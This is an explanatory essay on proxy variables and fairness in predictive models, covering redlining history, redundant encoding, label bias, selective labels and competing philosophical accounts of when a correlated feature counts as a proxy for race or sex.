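# Proxy variables and the choice of relevant features in fair prediction

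## What is a proxy variable, and why is it not enough to leave out race or sex?

A proxy variable is a piece of information that stands in for another. In work on fair prediction, what it stands in for is a protected trait: race, sex, national origin or some other characteristic on which the law or morality restricts decisions. Universities, employers and lenders all try to predict how people will perform, and they do it from things like grades, certificates, work history and address. Some of these carry a good deal of information about race or sex, so an institution that never looks at either can still end up treating groups very differently. (Scholars disagree about what, beyond correlation, makes a piece of information a proxy.)

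The standard historical example is redlining, the practice of denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for a loan. According to Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* (2023), American lenders did this before the federal government was involved, but the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) made it national policy from 1934 until the 1960s. The FHA insured mortgages that private lenders wrote, and borrowers wanted the insurance because it came with lower interest rates and longer terms. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021) report in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* that by 1940 the agency insured 13 percent of outstanding debt on one- to four-family homes.

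The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* of February 1938 sets out how the agency judged a location. A valuer scored it on eight "features" worth up to 100 points in total: up to 40 for the security of local incomes, 20 for "protection from adverse influences", 10 each for transport and general appeal, and 5 each for four smaller items. A "reject" on any feature meant a recommendation to refuse insurance. The manual presented the total as a forecast of the risk at that site over the next twenty to twenty-five years.

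Valuers considered race under several headings. For the 20-point feature, they had to check whether "incompatible racial and social groups" lived in the surrounding area and predict whether those groups would move in. A local school with many pupils of a race considered incompatible counted against a neighbourhood. A park or a wide road could improve a mark, partly because it might keep such groups out.

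A *feature* is a piece of information about a person that a predictor takes as input, such as the person's address or a score for that address. The *target* is the outcome to be predicted, which in the FHA manual was trouble with the mortgage. A *label* is the recorded value of the target for a past case, such as a note in a lender's files that a borrower stopped paying in the third year. Such records can measure the target badly. The protected trait was race, which the FHA used openly, looking at the race of the neighbours as well as at the property. Anyone who later received only the location score would still have had information about race, because the FHA had used race to set the score.

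As a result, almost no Black households received FHA-insured loans. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) identifies only 25 in Baltimore with such loans between 1935 and 1940. A large share of those loans went to one upscale Black neighbourhood whose covenants barred white occupants.

Maps from a different agency suggest that striking race out of the forms would not have helped much. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), which refinanced troubled mortgages during the Depression, drew colour-coded maps that graded neighbourhoods from A (green) to D (red). The maps probably did little redlining themselves, because the HOLC had made about 90 percent of its loans before it began mapping and the FHA's pattern of exclusion was already in place. But they do show how professional risk assessors judged neighbourhoods. In *The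 HOLC Maps*, Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023) matched almost 300,000 addresses in large northern cities to census records and found over 95 percent of Black homeowners in D zones. To estimate how much of this came from drawing boundaries to capture Black families, they moved households across the C–D line on paper until any suspicious clustering disappeared. Racial bias in drawing the maps could explain at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration. Decades of discrimination in jobs, housing and credit had left most Black families deep inside areas with the cheapest housing and the worst-paid residents, so mapmakers with no interest in race would probably have drawn much the same map.

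In the same study, 92 percent of the homeowners in D zones were white. So although you could be nearly certain that a Black homeowner lived in a D zone, you could infer little about a homeowner's race from the grade alone. A single feature can apply to almost everyone in a group and still be a poor guide to who belongs to it.

### How a blind model reproduces the difference

The FHA printed its weights in a manual, but a modern lender or employer usually has a program find them. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, described this process to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as learning by example. The employer gives the computer many records of past employees, each labeled, for example, "good" or "not good", and the computer finds which details best separate the two groups. It then checks new applicants for those details.

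*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses X for the features, Y for the target and A for the protected trait. The ideal result of training is a score r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the share of people with features x who have the outcome Y = 1, such as repaying a loan. The lender then accepts everyone who scores above a cut-off, which it sets according to how bad it considers each kind of mistake.

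A *blind model* is one that gets X without A. It is trained only for accuracy, and outcomes in the data often differ between groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for several datasets that are widely used in fairness research. In one on income, 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women earn over $50,000. In another, on German credit, 73 percent of people over 25 count as good risks, against 58 percent of younger people. A model that predicted these outcomes perfectly would reproduce both gaps exactly, even without sex or age as an input, because its predictions would be identical to the outcomes.

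Real models are imperfect, and a blind one may reproduce only part of the gap. The size of that part depends on how well the features together predict the trait. If X is statistically independent of A, the ideal score has the same average in every group. If the features predict the trait perfectly, the ideal score's average in each group equals that group's true rate, as it would if the model used the trait directly. Most datasets fall between these two cases, and they tend to get closer to the second as an institution collects more features.

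### Redundant encoding

In an example from the textbook, visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States when the book was written. You can't tell a person's sex from one visit to one website, but a browsing history contains many such hints, and together they allow quite accurate guesses. This is called *redundant encoding*. The other features already contain the information about the trait, so the column that records it adds little or nothing.

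Features that each weakly predict a trait can together predict it accurately. Suppose half the population has the trait, and each yes/no feature matches it 60 percent of the time, with independent errors. If we guess a person's trait by a majority vote of the features, one feature gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. With three features, the guess is right when at least two match the trait, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, or about 65 percent. Accuracy rises to 85 percent with 25 features and 98 percent with 101.

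Suppose 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other repay their loans, and the features carry no information about repayment except through group membership. A lender's program receives the result of the vote but not the trait, and it accepts anyone whose expected repayment rate is above 85 percent.

| Number of features | Trait guessed correctly | Gap between the groups' average scores (true gap: 10 points) | Accepted in each group |
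|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points | 60% and 40% |
| 25 | 85% | 4.8 points | 85% and 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 9.2 points | 98% and 2% |

With 101 weak features, the blind lender behaves almost exactly like one that reads the applicant's group on the form. The last column shows that a ten-point difference in repayment has become a near-total difference in access to credit, because the cut-off turns small differences in score into approval or refusal. The case is extreme by design, since these features are only stand-ins for group. Real features also carry information about the individual, so scores vary more within each group and the result is less extreme.

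Assuming that features are independent also overstates the guesser's accuracy, because real features overlap. Postcode, school and shopping habits, for example, all partly reflect where somebody lives. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 101 features are about as informative as nine independent ones, and the vote is right about 73 percent of the time rather than 98. Adding thousands more features with the same correlation would barely improve accuracy.

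Other simplifications have the opposite effect. The vote counts every feature equally, while a trained model can give more weight to the informative ones. Some real features are also far more than 60 percent accurate. For example, a first name on a résumé is often enough to infer sex.

The even split also matters, because if only one person in ten had the trait, someone who always guessed "no" would be right 90 percent of the time without any information about the person. For this reason researchers often prefer a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the size of the groups. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second model to predict the protected trait from all the other variables and calculating its AUC.

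### Why a list of forbidden variables fails

One way to try to prevent discrimination is to bar algorithms from using protected traits or close proxies for them. Machine-learning researchers call this idea "fairness through unawareness" and widely regard it as naive (Xiang, 2022). The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed to shield housing algorithms from one kind of discrimination claim if they met this condition, but the final rule dropped the language on algorithms (Xiang, 2022).

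A list bans variables one at a time, but a model uses them all together. No inspector would think of banning any of the 101 features above, because each alone predicts group membership barely better than a coin toss. If the inspector did ban the strongest few, the next few would supply much of the same information. Prince and Schwarcz argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that models in general will find less intuitive proxies when denied the most intuitive ones. This can happen without anyone intending it. If group membership helps predict the target, any features that reveal it improve accuracy, and training favors whatever improves accuracy.

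Some data have no obvious features to remove. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a start-up that predicts income from a person's genome. Its predictions would probably be better than chance in the United States, because DNA contains information about ancestry and ancestry correlates with income. Deleting a few genetic markers would not remove the information about ancestry. Photographs of the retina pose a similar problem, since models can distinguish men's from women's with very high accuracy.

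A list of banned features also fails if it includes every feature that correlates with the trait at all. When the groups differ in the target, the target itself correlates with the trait, so any feature that predicts the target very well must also correlate with the trait to some degree. The ban would therefore remove the best predictors, including those that nobody thinks are unfair.

When a model uses only a few hand-picked features, there may be no redundant encoding of the trait, so leaving the trait out does hide it. Hiding it may still be unwise. The right medication sometimes depends on race, when race tracks some underlying cause, and the textbook warns that forcing prescriptions to ignore this connection can harm the patient.

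### Two legal ideas and two questions

Discrimination law has two relevant concepts. The first is *disparate treatment*, the US term for treating people differently because of a protected trait, which European lawyers call direct discrimination. The FHA's marks for the race of the neighbours are a clear example. The Federal Reserve today defines redlining as illegal disparate treatment, and its definition covers the race of an area's residents as well as the applicant's.

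*Disparate impact*, called indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In the classic American employment case, the worker first shows that the harm is disproportionate. The employer may then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the worker may reply that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

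A model that leaves out race or sex appears to avoid disparate treatment but may still cause disparate impact. Cofone calls this a paradox in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, because a decision-maker must ignore the trait to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. For instance, an employer that never records race cannot easily find out whether its hiring model rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants.

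The legal terms involve two questions that people often confuse: whether a feature, alone or in combination with others, reveals the trait, and whether it is a fair basis for the decision. The first question is statistical, and the AUC of a model that predicts the trait from the features largely answers it. Measuring correlations does not answer the second. For example, birth month reveals almost nothing about race, but it would still be an absurd reason to refuse someone a mortgage.

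Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which workers would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. It removed the feature because American cities are racially segregated, so distance could correlate strongly with race. Other companies used the same information for the same purpose. Barocas and Selbst (2016), who describe the case in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, see no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with membership in a protected group to be a concern, or how relevant it must be to justify using it despite the correlation. Predictive success doesn't settle the question either. They point out that some of the most useful regularities in a dataset are "really just preexisting patterns of exclusion and inequality".

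## How does earlier inequality get into the data?

Differences between groups are often in the data before anyone trains a model. Many come from *structural inequality*, meaning lasting differences in opportunity and resources that institutions and past treatment have produced. *Leakage* is the passage of a protected trait, or of earlier disadvantage tied to it, into a prediction through other features or the label. (Machine-learning engineers also use the word for the unrelated mistake of training a model on its test data.) It has six main routes:

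- People have unequal access to the thing that a feature records.
- Segregation ties addresses to race and wealth.
- A feature measures one group less accurately than another.
- The labels come from biased decisions, or from a poor stand-in for the real target.
- The institution knows outcomes only for people it accepted before.
- Today's decisions change the features that people have tomorrow.

### Unequal access

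A certificate shows that its holder passed a course. An applicant without one may have failed the course, or may have gone to a school that didn't teach it.

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants to a university, and 500 in each group are able, meaning they would complete the degree. Schools offered a certificate course to 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, regardless of ability. Everyone offered the course took it, and among them 75 percent of the able applicants and 25 percent of the others passed.

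| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the course | 400 (300 able) | 200 (150 able) |
| Took the course and failed | 400 (100 able) | 200 (50 able) |
| Never had the chance | 200 (100 able) | 600 (300 able) |

In both groups, 75 percent of certificate holders are able. If the university checked whether the certificate predicts success equally well in A and B, it would find no difference. Yet if it admits only certificate holders, it admits 60 percent of A's able applicants and 30 percent of B's.

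The mistake comes from how the university interprets a missing certificate. Without other information, it has to give all 1,400 people who lack one the same estimate, a 39 percent chance of being able. The actual chance is 25 percent for those who failed the course and 50 percent for those who never had the opportunity to take it. These two figures are the same in both groups, so once the university records whether each applicant's school offered the course, the applicant's group would add no information about ability.

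How much the extra record helps depends on the number of places. The next table assumes that the university fills its places in order of estimated ability and draws lots among people with equal estimates.

| Places | Able applicants admitted from A and B, certificate only | The same, with a record of access | Able students admitted in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% and 30% | 60% and 30% | 450 either way |
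| 1,000 | 71% and 50% | 70% and 60% | rises from 607 to 650 |
| 1,200 | 77% and 60% | 75% and 75% | rises from 686 to 750 |

With 600 places, the record changes nothing, because the 600 certificate holders are still the safest choice. With 1,000 places, it halves the gap, and with 1,200 it closes the gap. Offering the course to everyone would do better. Each group would have 500 certificate holders, and the university could admit 1,000 students, 750 of them able.

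Ignoring the certificate would be a poor remedy here. With 600 places and no other information, the university would have to choose at random among 2,000 people and would admit 30 percent of the able applicants in each group. Group B's able applicants would be no better off, and group A's would lose half their places. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, study a formal model in which a required test gives the college information but excludes people who can't take it. In their simulations, dropping the test improves every measure in some realistic cases and worsens every measure in others. The result depends on what the college knows from other features and on how the requirement changes who applies.

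### Segregation

The HOLC's maps showed how closely neighbourhood was tied to race in the 1930s. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, note that zip code still correlates with race, partly because of racial stratification.

An institution can collect this information without asking for an address. Kassam and Marino describe a Dutch car insurer whose customers install a device that transmits the car's location and speed every minute. They also cite the writer Cathy O'Neil's point that someone who commutes to a low-paid job at irregular hours may often have to drive through statistically unsafe areas, and that an insurer that tracks this will charge them more.

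Poverty also affects the outcomes themselves. Poor people tend to file more insurance claims because they can't absorb small losses, so an insurer's model gets more accurate when it infers poverty from location. Black Americans are poorer on average, so they bear more of the cost.

### Features that measure one group less accurately

Some features are consistently inaccurate for one group. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African-American test-takers. The score may therefore not measure their ability accurately.

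Other features are simply noisier for one group, which can do harm even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose ability follows the same bell curve in two groups, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A university has long school records for one group and short ones for the other. As a result, real ability accounts for 80 percent of the variance in the first group's scores and only 50 percent in the second's. The best estimate of ability pulls each score toward the average accordingly:

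- with a long record, 100 + 0.8 × (score − 100);
- with a short record, 100 + 0.5 × (score − 100).

An applicant who scores 130 gets an estimate of 124 with a long record and 115 with a short one. If the university admits everyone with an estimate above 120, it takes 6.8 percent of applicants with long records and 3.0 percent of those with short ones, although 9.1 percent of each group is really above that level. Using raw scores instead would admit more applicants with short records, but more of them would get in by luck. Lenders have a similar problem with applicants whose credit histories are short.

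### Underlying qualities and observed data

The certificate example was easy to analyse because it stipulated who was able, which a real university can't see. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the *construct space*, the qualities a decision-maker would like to know, from the *observed space*, the measurements it has. For instance, an employer may want to know how well an applicant understands the job, but sees only years of experience.

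Since nobody can inspect the construct space, any claim that a decision is fair rests on an assumption about it. Friedler and colleagues identify two, which they treat as opposed worldviews:

- "What you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG) assumes that the data show people as they are. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data differs from the true distance between them by no more than a small amount.
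- "We're all equal" (WAE) assumes that groups are alike underneath. Formally, the distributions of the underlying qualities in any two groups are almost the same, so a gap in the data comes from the way the data arose.

Each assumption supports a different rule. If the data are accurate, an institution can treat similar people similarly by giving similar scores to people with similar data, although a yes/no cut-off will always separate some people who are nearly identical. If the groups are alike, the institution can avoid discrimination by giving them similar outcomes. But if it equalizes outcomes when the groups really differ, it will turn down better-qualified members of one group in favour of less qualified members of the other.

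Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading of WAE, in which groups do differ but the institution should act as though they didn't, because the differences come from things outside people's control, such as the local school. This reading makes WAE partly a moral position. Given the same test scores, a college that wants to reward achievement at the time of application might accept the data as they are, while one that wants to reward potential at birth might not. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that the supposed conflict between treating individuals alike and treating groups alike is really a dispute between these worldviews.

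*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two views can't both be true when recorded outcomes differ between groups. The data alone often can't show which is right. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), Yeom and Tschantz give the example of two groups that reoffend equally often, while the police arrest one of them more. The recorded rates differ, and without a measure of actual offending, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from policing or from behaviour.

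The certificates are just as ambiguous. The university sees 400 certificate holders in group A and 200 in group B, and 75 percent of those it admits do well. It would see the same figures if everybody had taken the course and every able person had passed, but A had 300 able applicants and B only 150. The university can rule out this second explanation if it learns that most of B's schools never taught the course and that pass rates were equal among those who took it. It still has to assume that schools did not offer the course to their ablest pupils first. The truth can also lie between the two worldviews, where the groups really differ but by less than the measurements suggest.

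### Biased labels

The label may be flawed even if every feature is sound. Suppose a company promotes Black employees less often because of racism. Kassam and Marino explain that a model trained on the company's promotion records will predict that Black applicants will be less successful.

Sometimes the record is accurate but the outcome results from discrimination. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article in which Kusner and Loftus discuss employers who are less likely to hire people with disabilities, which makes it harder for those people to repay loans. The missed payments are real, and the label measures what the lender wants to know. The unfair treatment happened in the job market, so correcting the lender's records would not help.

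In other cases an institution picks a label that is easy to measure but differs from what it cares about. The best-documented example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used one. They had records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

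The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8.

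The scores forecast spending about right for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transport, job and child-care demands, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured variable.

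The researchers then trained three new models, again without race, and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the model trained on total cost.

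The study's better-known estimate, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation. It replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black patients, based on the illnesses they turned out to have. No model has that information in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a new label can achieve. Doctors' judgment made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from picking at random among people with similar scores.

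The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Outcomes only for people accepted before

A university learns what grades a student gets only if it accepts the student. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) uses this example to explain the *selective labels* problem. *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) notes that employers have outcomes only for the people they hired. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases in medical testing, child welfare and financial auditing.

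The university that admitted only certificate holders has results for 600 students and none for the other 1,400 applicants, so it can't discover that half of the applicants who never had access to the course would have succeeded. If it tests its model for fairness on its own students, the two groups will look identical. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) argues that the comparison should at least cover the population on which the institution will use the model.

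Lenders often use *reject inference* to estimate how rejected applicants would have performed. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston et al., 2021) describes versions that extrapolate from accepted applicants or give some of them more weight. Extrapolation works only if rejected applicants would have performed like accepted applicants with similar features, and lenders can't check this without accepting some applicants they would otherwise reject.

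An institution can do that deliberately. If the university admitted 5 percent of the people without certificates at random, it would get results for 70 of them and could count each one as 20. Estimates from so few people are noisy, and they get noisier as the chance of acceptance falls. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness over time. Its method combines known outcomes with predicted ones and accounts for how confident the predictions are. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system with access to every true outcome.

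### Feedback

Decisions also change the people institutions will judge later. Kusner and Loftus imagine a single parent who applies for a scholarship. With the money, the parent can work fewer hours, study more and get better grades, which improve the chances of admission to law school. The law school sees only the grades. If the scholarship algorithm was unfair to single parents, the grades partly reflect its decisions, even though they look like a record of merit.

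Applicants also react to an institution's reputation. *The Fragility of Fairness* cites work in which people apply to the firms where they expect to succeed. After years of discrimination, a firm may get few applications from the group it used to reject. It could then treat its current applicants equally and pass a fairness test, even though its past discrimination affected who applied.

### Which kind of bias does most harm?

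Ceccon and colleagues compared biased labels and strong proxies with *underrepresentation*, or having too few examples of a group in the training data. They tested eight combinations of dataset and protected trait, using seven datasets. They degraded the training data in controlled ways, left the test data unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times. To create label bias, they changed positive labels in the disadvantaged group to negative ones, for example by recording high-earning women as low earners.

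Their main measure was the gap in true positive rates, which is the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's. A group's true positive rate is the share of its truly positive cases that the model identifies. The AUC column in the table shows how well the other features together predict the trait.

| Dataset and trait | AUC for the trait | Gap, original data | Gap, group absent from training | Gap, 20% of positives flipped | Gap, all positives flipped |
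|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Local crime rates, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
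| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Underrepresentation had surprisingly little effect. Even when the disadvantaged group was absent from the training data, the gap grew by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight cases. Label bias was much more harmful. In the income data, mislabeling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as leaving all women out of training.

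Biased labels did the most harm in datasets where the other features revealed the trait, because a model can then apply the falsely low success rate to the disadvantaged group alone. If the features barely predict group membership, the false labels lower predictions for everyone. This happened in the employment data, where the true positive rate also fell for the advantaged group, so the small gap there partly reflects errors in both groups. As the researchers removed the features most correlated with the trait one by one, the same false labels widened the gap less.

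Adding more people from a disadvantaged group to the training data can widen the gap if their labels are wrong. When a fifth of the positive labels were flipped, the gap was smaller in six of the eight cases if the group was left out of training entirely. Most of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for excluding the group.

The experiments cover only three kinds of bias, so they don't show how harmful unequal access, selective labels or feedback would be by comparison. The flipped labels were also artificial, and the "unbiased" test data were the original records, which may already have been biased. An institution that tests a model on its own records has a similar problem, because a model that reproduces biased labels will look accurate. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and compare them,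 as Obermeyer and colleagues did with cost and illness.

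## When is a correlated feature a proxy?

Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a feature a proxy beyond its correlation with race or sex. They look for a further condition because a ban on every correlated feature would also remove the best predictors.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two matters of degree that people often conflate. *Proxy capacity* is how accurately a feature or set of features can recreate the protected trait. *Proxy use* is how much a model's predictions depend on a feature that has this capacity.

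A feature can have the capacity to predict a protected attribute without a model using that capacity. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, give the example of photographs of faces. A program could probably work out skin colour from them quite accurately, but a model trained on them doesn't necessarily rely on skin colour. A model can also depend heavily on a feature that can't predict race, such as birth month, without using a proxy for race.

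Even a feature that carries information about race and is used by the model may not be a proxy for race. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The allele is more common in some racial groups, so the test carries information about race. Yet it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race, because the test and the disease are much more closely related to each other than either is to race.

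*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) also requires both capacity and use, but under its strictest definition the feature and the trait must each predict the other. At a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the changing room a person uses is a proxy for sex because each reveals the other. A locker number doesn't qualify, because it reveals the user's sex but can't be predicted from it. The HOLC's D grade wouldn't qualify either, because most homeowners in D zones were white.

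Four cases show how the main accounts differ. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, discusses all of them:

- **Support group.** The law bars a life insurer from using genetic information. Its model uses membership of a Facebook group for people with a particular genetic disease.
- **Postcode.** A blind lending model uses postcode, and the bank turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino applicants.
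- **Women's college.** A hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two American women's colleges.
- **Veterans.** Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. In 1979, 97.7 percent of American veterans were men, and the armed forces still kept women out of most positions.

### Statistical accounts

If any correlation is enough, all four features are proxies, and so is the sickle cell test. Prince and Schwarcz also require the feature to predict the target *only* because of its link with the trait. If F is the feature, Y the target and A the trait, this means that F predicts Y on its own, but P(Y = 1 | F, A) = P(Y = 1 | A), so the feature adds no information about the target once we know the trait.

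The support group fits this well. Suppose 40 percent of people with the mutation make a claim, compared with 10 percent of people without it, and group membership makes no difference to either rate. If 80 percent of members have the mutation, 34 percent of members will claim, compared with barely more than 10 percent of non-members, among whom the mutation is rare. Membership is a strong predictor, but an insurer that already had everyone's genetic test results would learn nothing from it.

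Postcode doesn't meet the condition. It correlates with wealth and income as well as race, so it still helps to predict repayment among applicants of the same race. Hellman counts this as a failure of the account, because many people would call postcode a proxy here. The word "only" causes much of the problem, since a feature that got 95 percent of its predictive power from race wouldn't count as a proxy. Tschantz describes a graded alternative, in which an auditor checks how much less a model relies on the feature when the model is also given the trait.

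Whether attendance at a women's college is a proxy depends on the data. If the model was trained on ratings from a firm that undervalued all women equally, attendance predicts low ratings only because it indicates sex, so it is a proxy. If the firm undervalued these graduates even more than other women, attendance helps predict ratings even when sex is known, so it is no longer a proxy, although the graduates are worse off. The veterans' preference may have no prediction target, because a state can reward people for their service without predicting anything about them.

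Weerts and colleagues explain the causal idea behind the condition, which is that the trait has to lead to the outcome, directly or through something the model can't observe. For instance, women tend to drive more safely than men, so an insurer that can't measure careful driving may use part-time work as a stand-in for sex. Suppose instead that education affects both vocabulary and religious beliefs. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary may then disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary predicts performance because of education, not religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this disparate impact without a proxy.

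On this view, better data can sometimes solve the problem. If the insurer could measure careful driving directly, it would not need to infer sex from part-time work.

### History and intention

Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, the view that a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the trait because of past discrimination or injustice. Johnson takes a similar view in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). Hellman describes Johnson's view as saying that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against the group. Johnson doesn't require the feature to correlate with the trait today, but Tschantz thinks a feature that can't reveal the trait shouldn't be called a proxy.

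Postcode clearly counts as a proxy for race on the historical account, because housing discrimination helped to produce the correlation. Veteran status counts as a proxy for sex, because the armed forces' rules made most veterans men. Attendance at a women's college plausibly counts too, since many of these colleges opened when other colleges refused to admit women.

But the support group doesn't qualify, because people with a genetic disease and their families would want to share their experiences even in a society that had never discriminated against them. This is a problem for Kassam and Marino, who define proxy discrimination through correlations that result from social inequity but also apply the term to an insurer that charges people more for visiting a website about a genetic mutation.

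A third condition is intention. On this account, a feature is a proxy only if somebody chose it to pick out the group. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court asked whether the Massachusetts legislature had adopted a hiring preference for veterans "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. The Court found no such purpose.

This criterion fits deliberate evasion best. Tschantz mentions an employer that uses willingness to gather shopping carts to avoid workers with expensive health care. But as described, none of the four cases would involve a proxy, because nobody chose the feature in order to reach the group. Under it, machine learning would almost never involve proxies either, since a standard training program keeps whatever improves its predictions.

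### Features that are part of the trait

These accounts all assume that the trait is one thing and the feature another. Hu (2024), in *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, challenges that assumption. Hu holds that society constructs race, and that some of the correlations a program finds with being Black show what being Black socially consists in. A model that acts on one of these features acts on race itself, so it doesn't need a stand-in. (The same view casts doubt on causal models that treat race as a separate cause.)

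*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, gives some historical support for this. Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant, applied for US citizenship when the law restricted naturalisation to white people and people of African descent. An appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood" born in Punjab was white, and the Supreme Court said no. To decide Thind's race, the judges considered his caste, ancestry and birthplace, which a programmer today might list as proxies for race.

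Pregnancy and wheelchair use are clearer examples. In *Dekker*, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex. Hellman asks whether an employer that refuses to hire wheelchair users is relying on a proxy for disability or on disability itself.

Membership of the support group doesn't fit this account well, because people have the mutation whether or not they join. Attendance at a women's college seems doubtful too, because most women never attend one. Postcode is a harder case, because living in a segregated area may be part of what it is to be Black in some American cities. But the bank also turns down white people who live there, and it is hard to say that it rejects them for being Black. Being shut out of military service was arguably part of women's social position in the 1970s, though many men were not veterans either. To settle such cases,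 the account would need a criterion for which correlated features help to make up a trait and which merely accompany it.

| What makes the feature a proxy | Support group | Postcode | Women's college | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any correlation with the trait | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It predicts the target only through the trait | Yes | No | Depends on the data | No clear target |
| Past discrimination explains the link | No | Yes | Plausibly | Yes |
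| Someone chose it to pick out the group | No | No | No | No |
| It is part of the trait (so using it is using the trait) | No | Arguable | Doubtful | Arguable |

### Why Hellman thinks no account can win on its own

Hellman accepts that people use the word "proxy" in several of these ways and sees no fact that would make one of them correct. She therefore distinguishes a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a proxy is a feature that has some particular connection with the trait. In the normative sense, calling a feature a proxy means that we should treat a decision based on it as if it were based on the trait itself. The decision then needs the same strong justification, though it may still be permissible.

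Hellman thinks the examples mostly appeal to the normative sense. When people ask whether the support group is a proxy for a genetic mutation, they are really asking whether the insurer should face the same rules as if it had used a genetic test. Johnson aims to give a descriptive theory but assumes that if a case "feels morally dubious", the feature probably has a significant connection with the protected group. Hellman replies that a theory built on such reactions may reflect what we ought to do about a feature.

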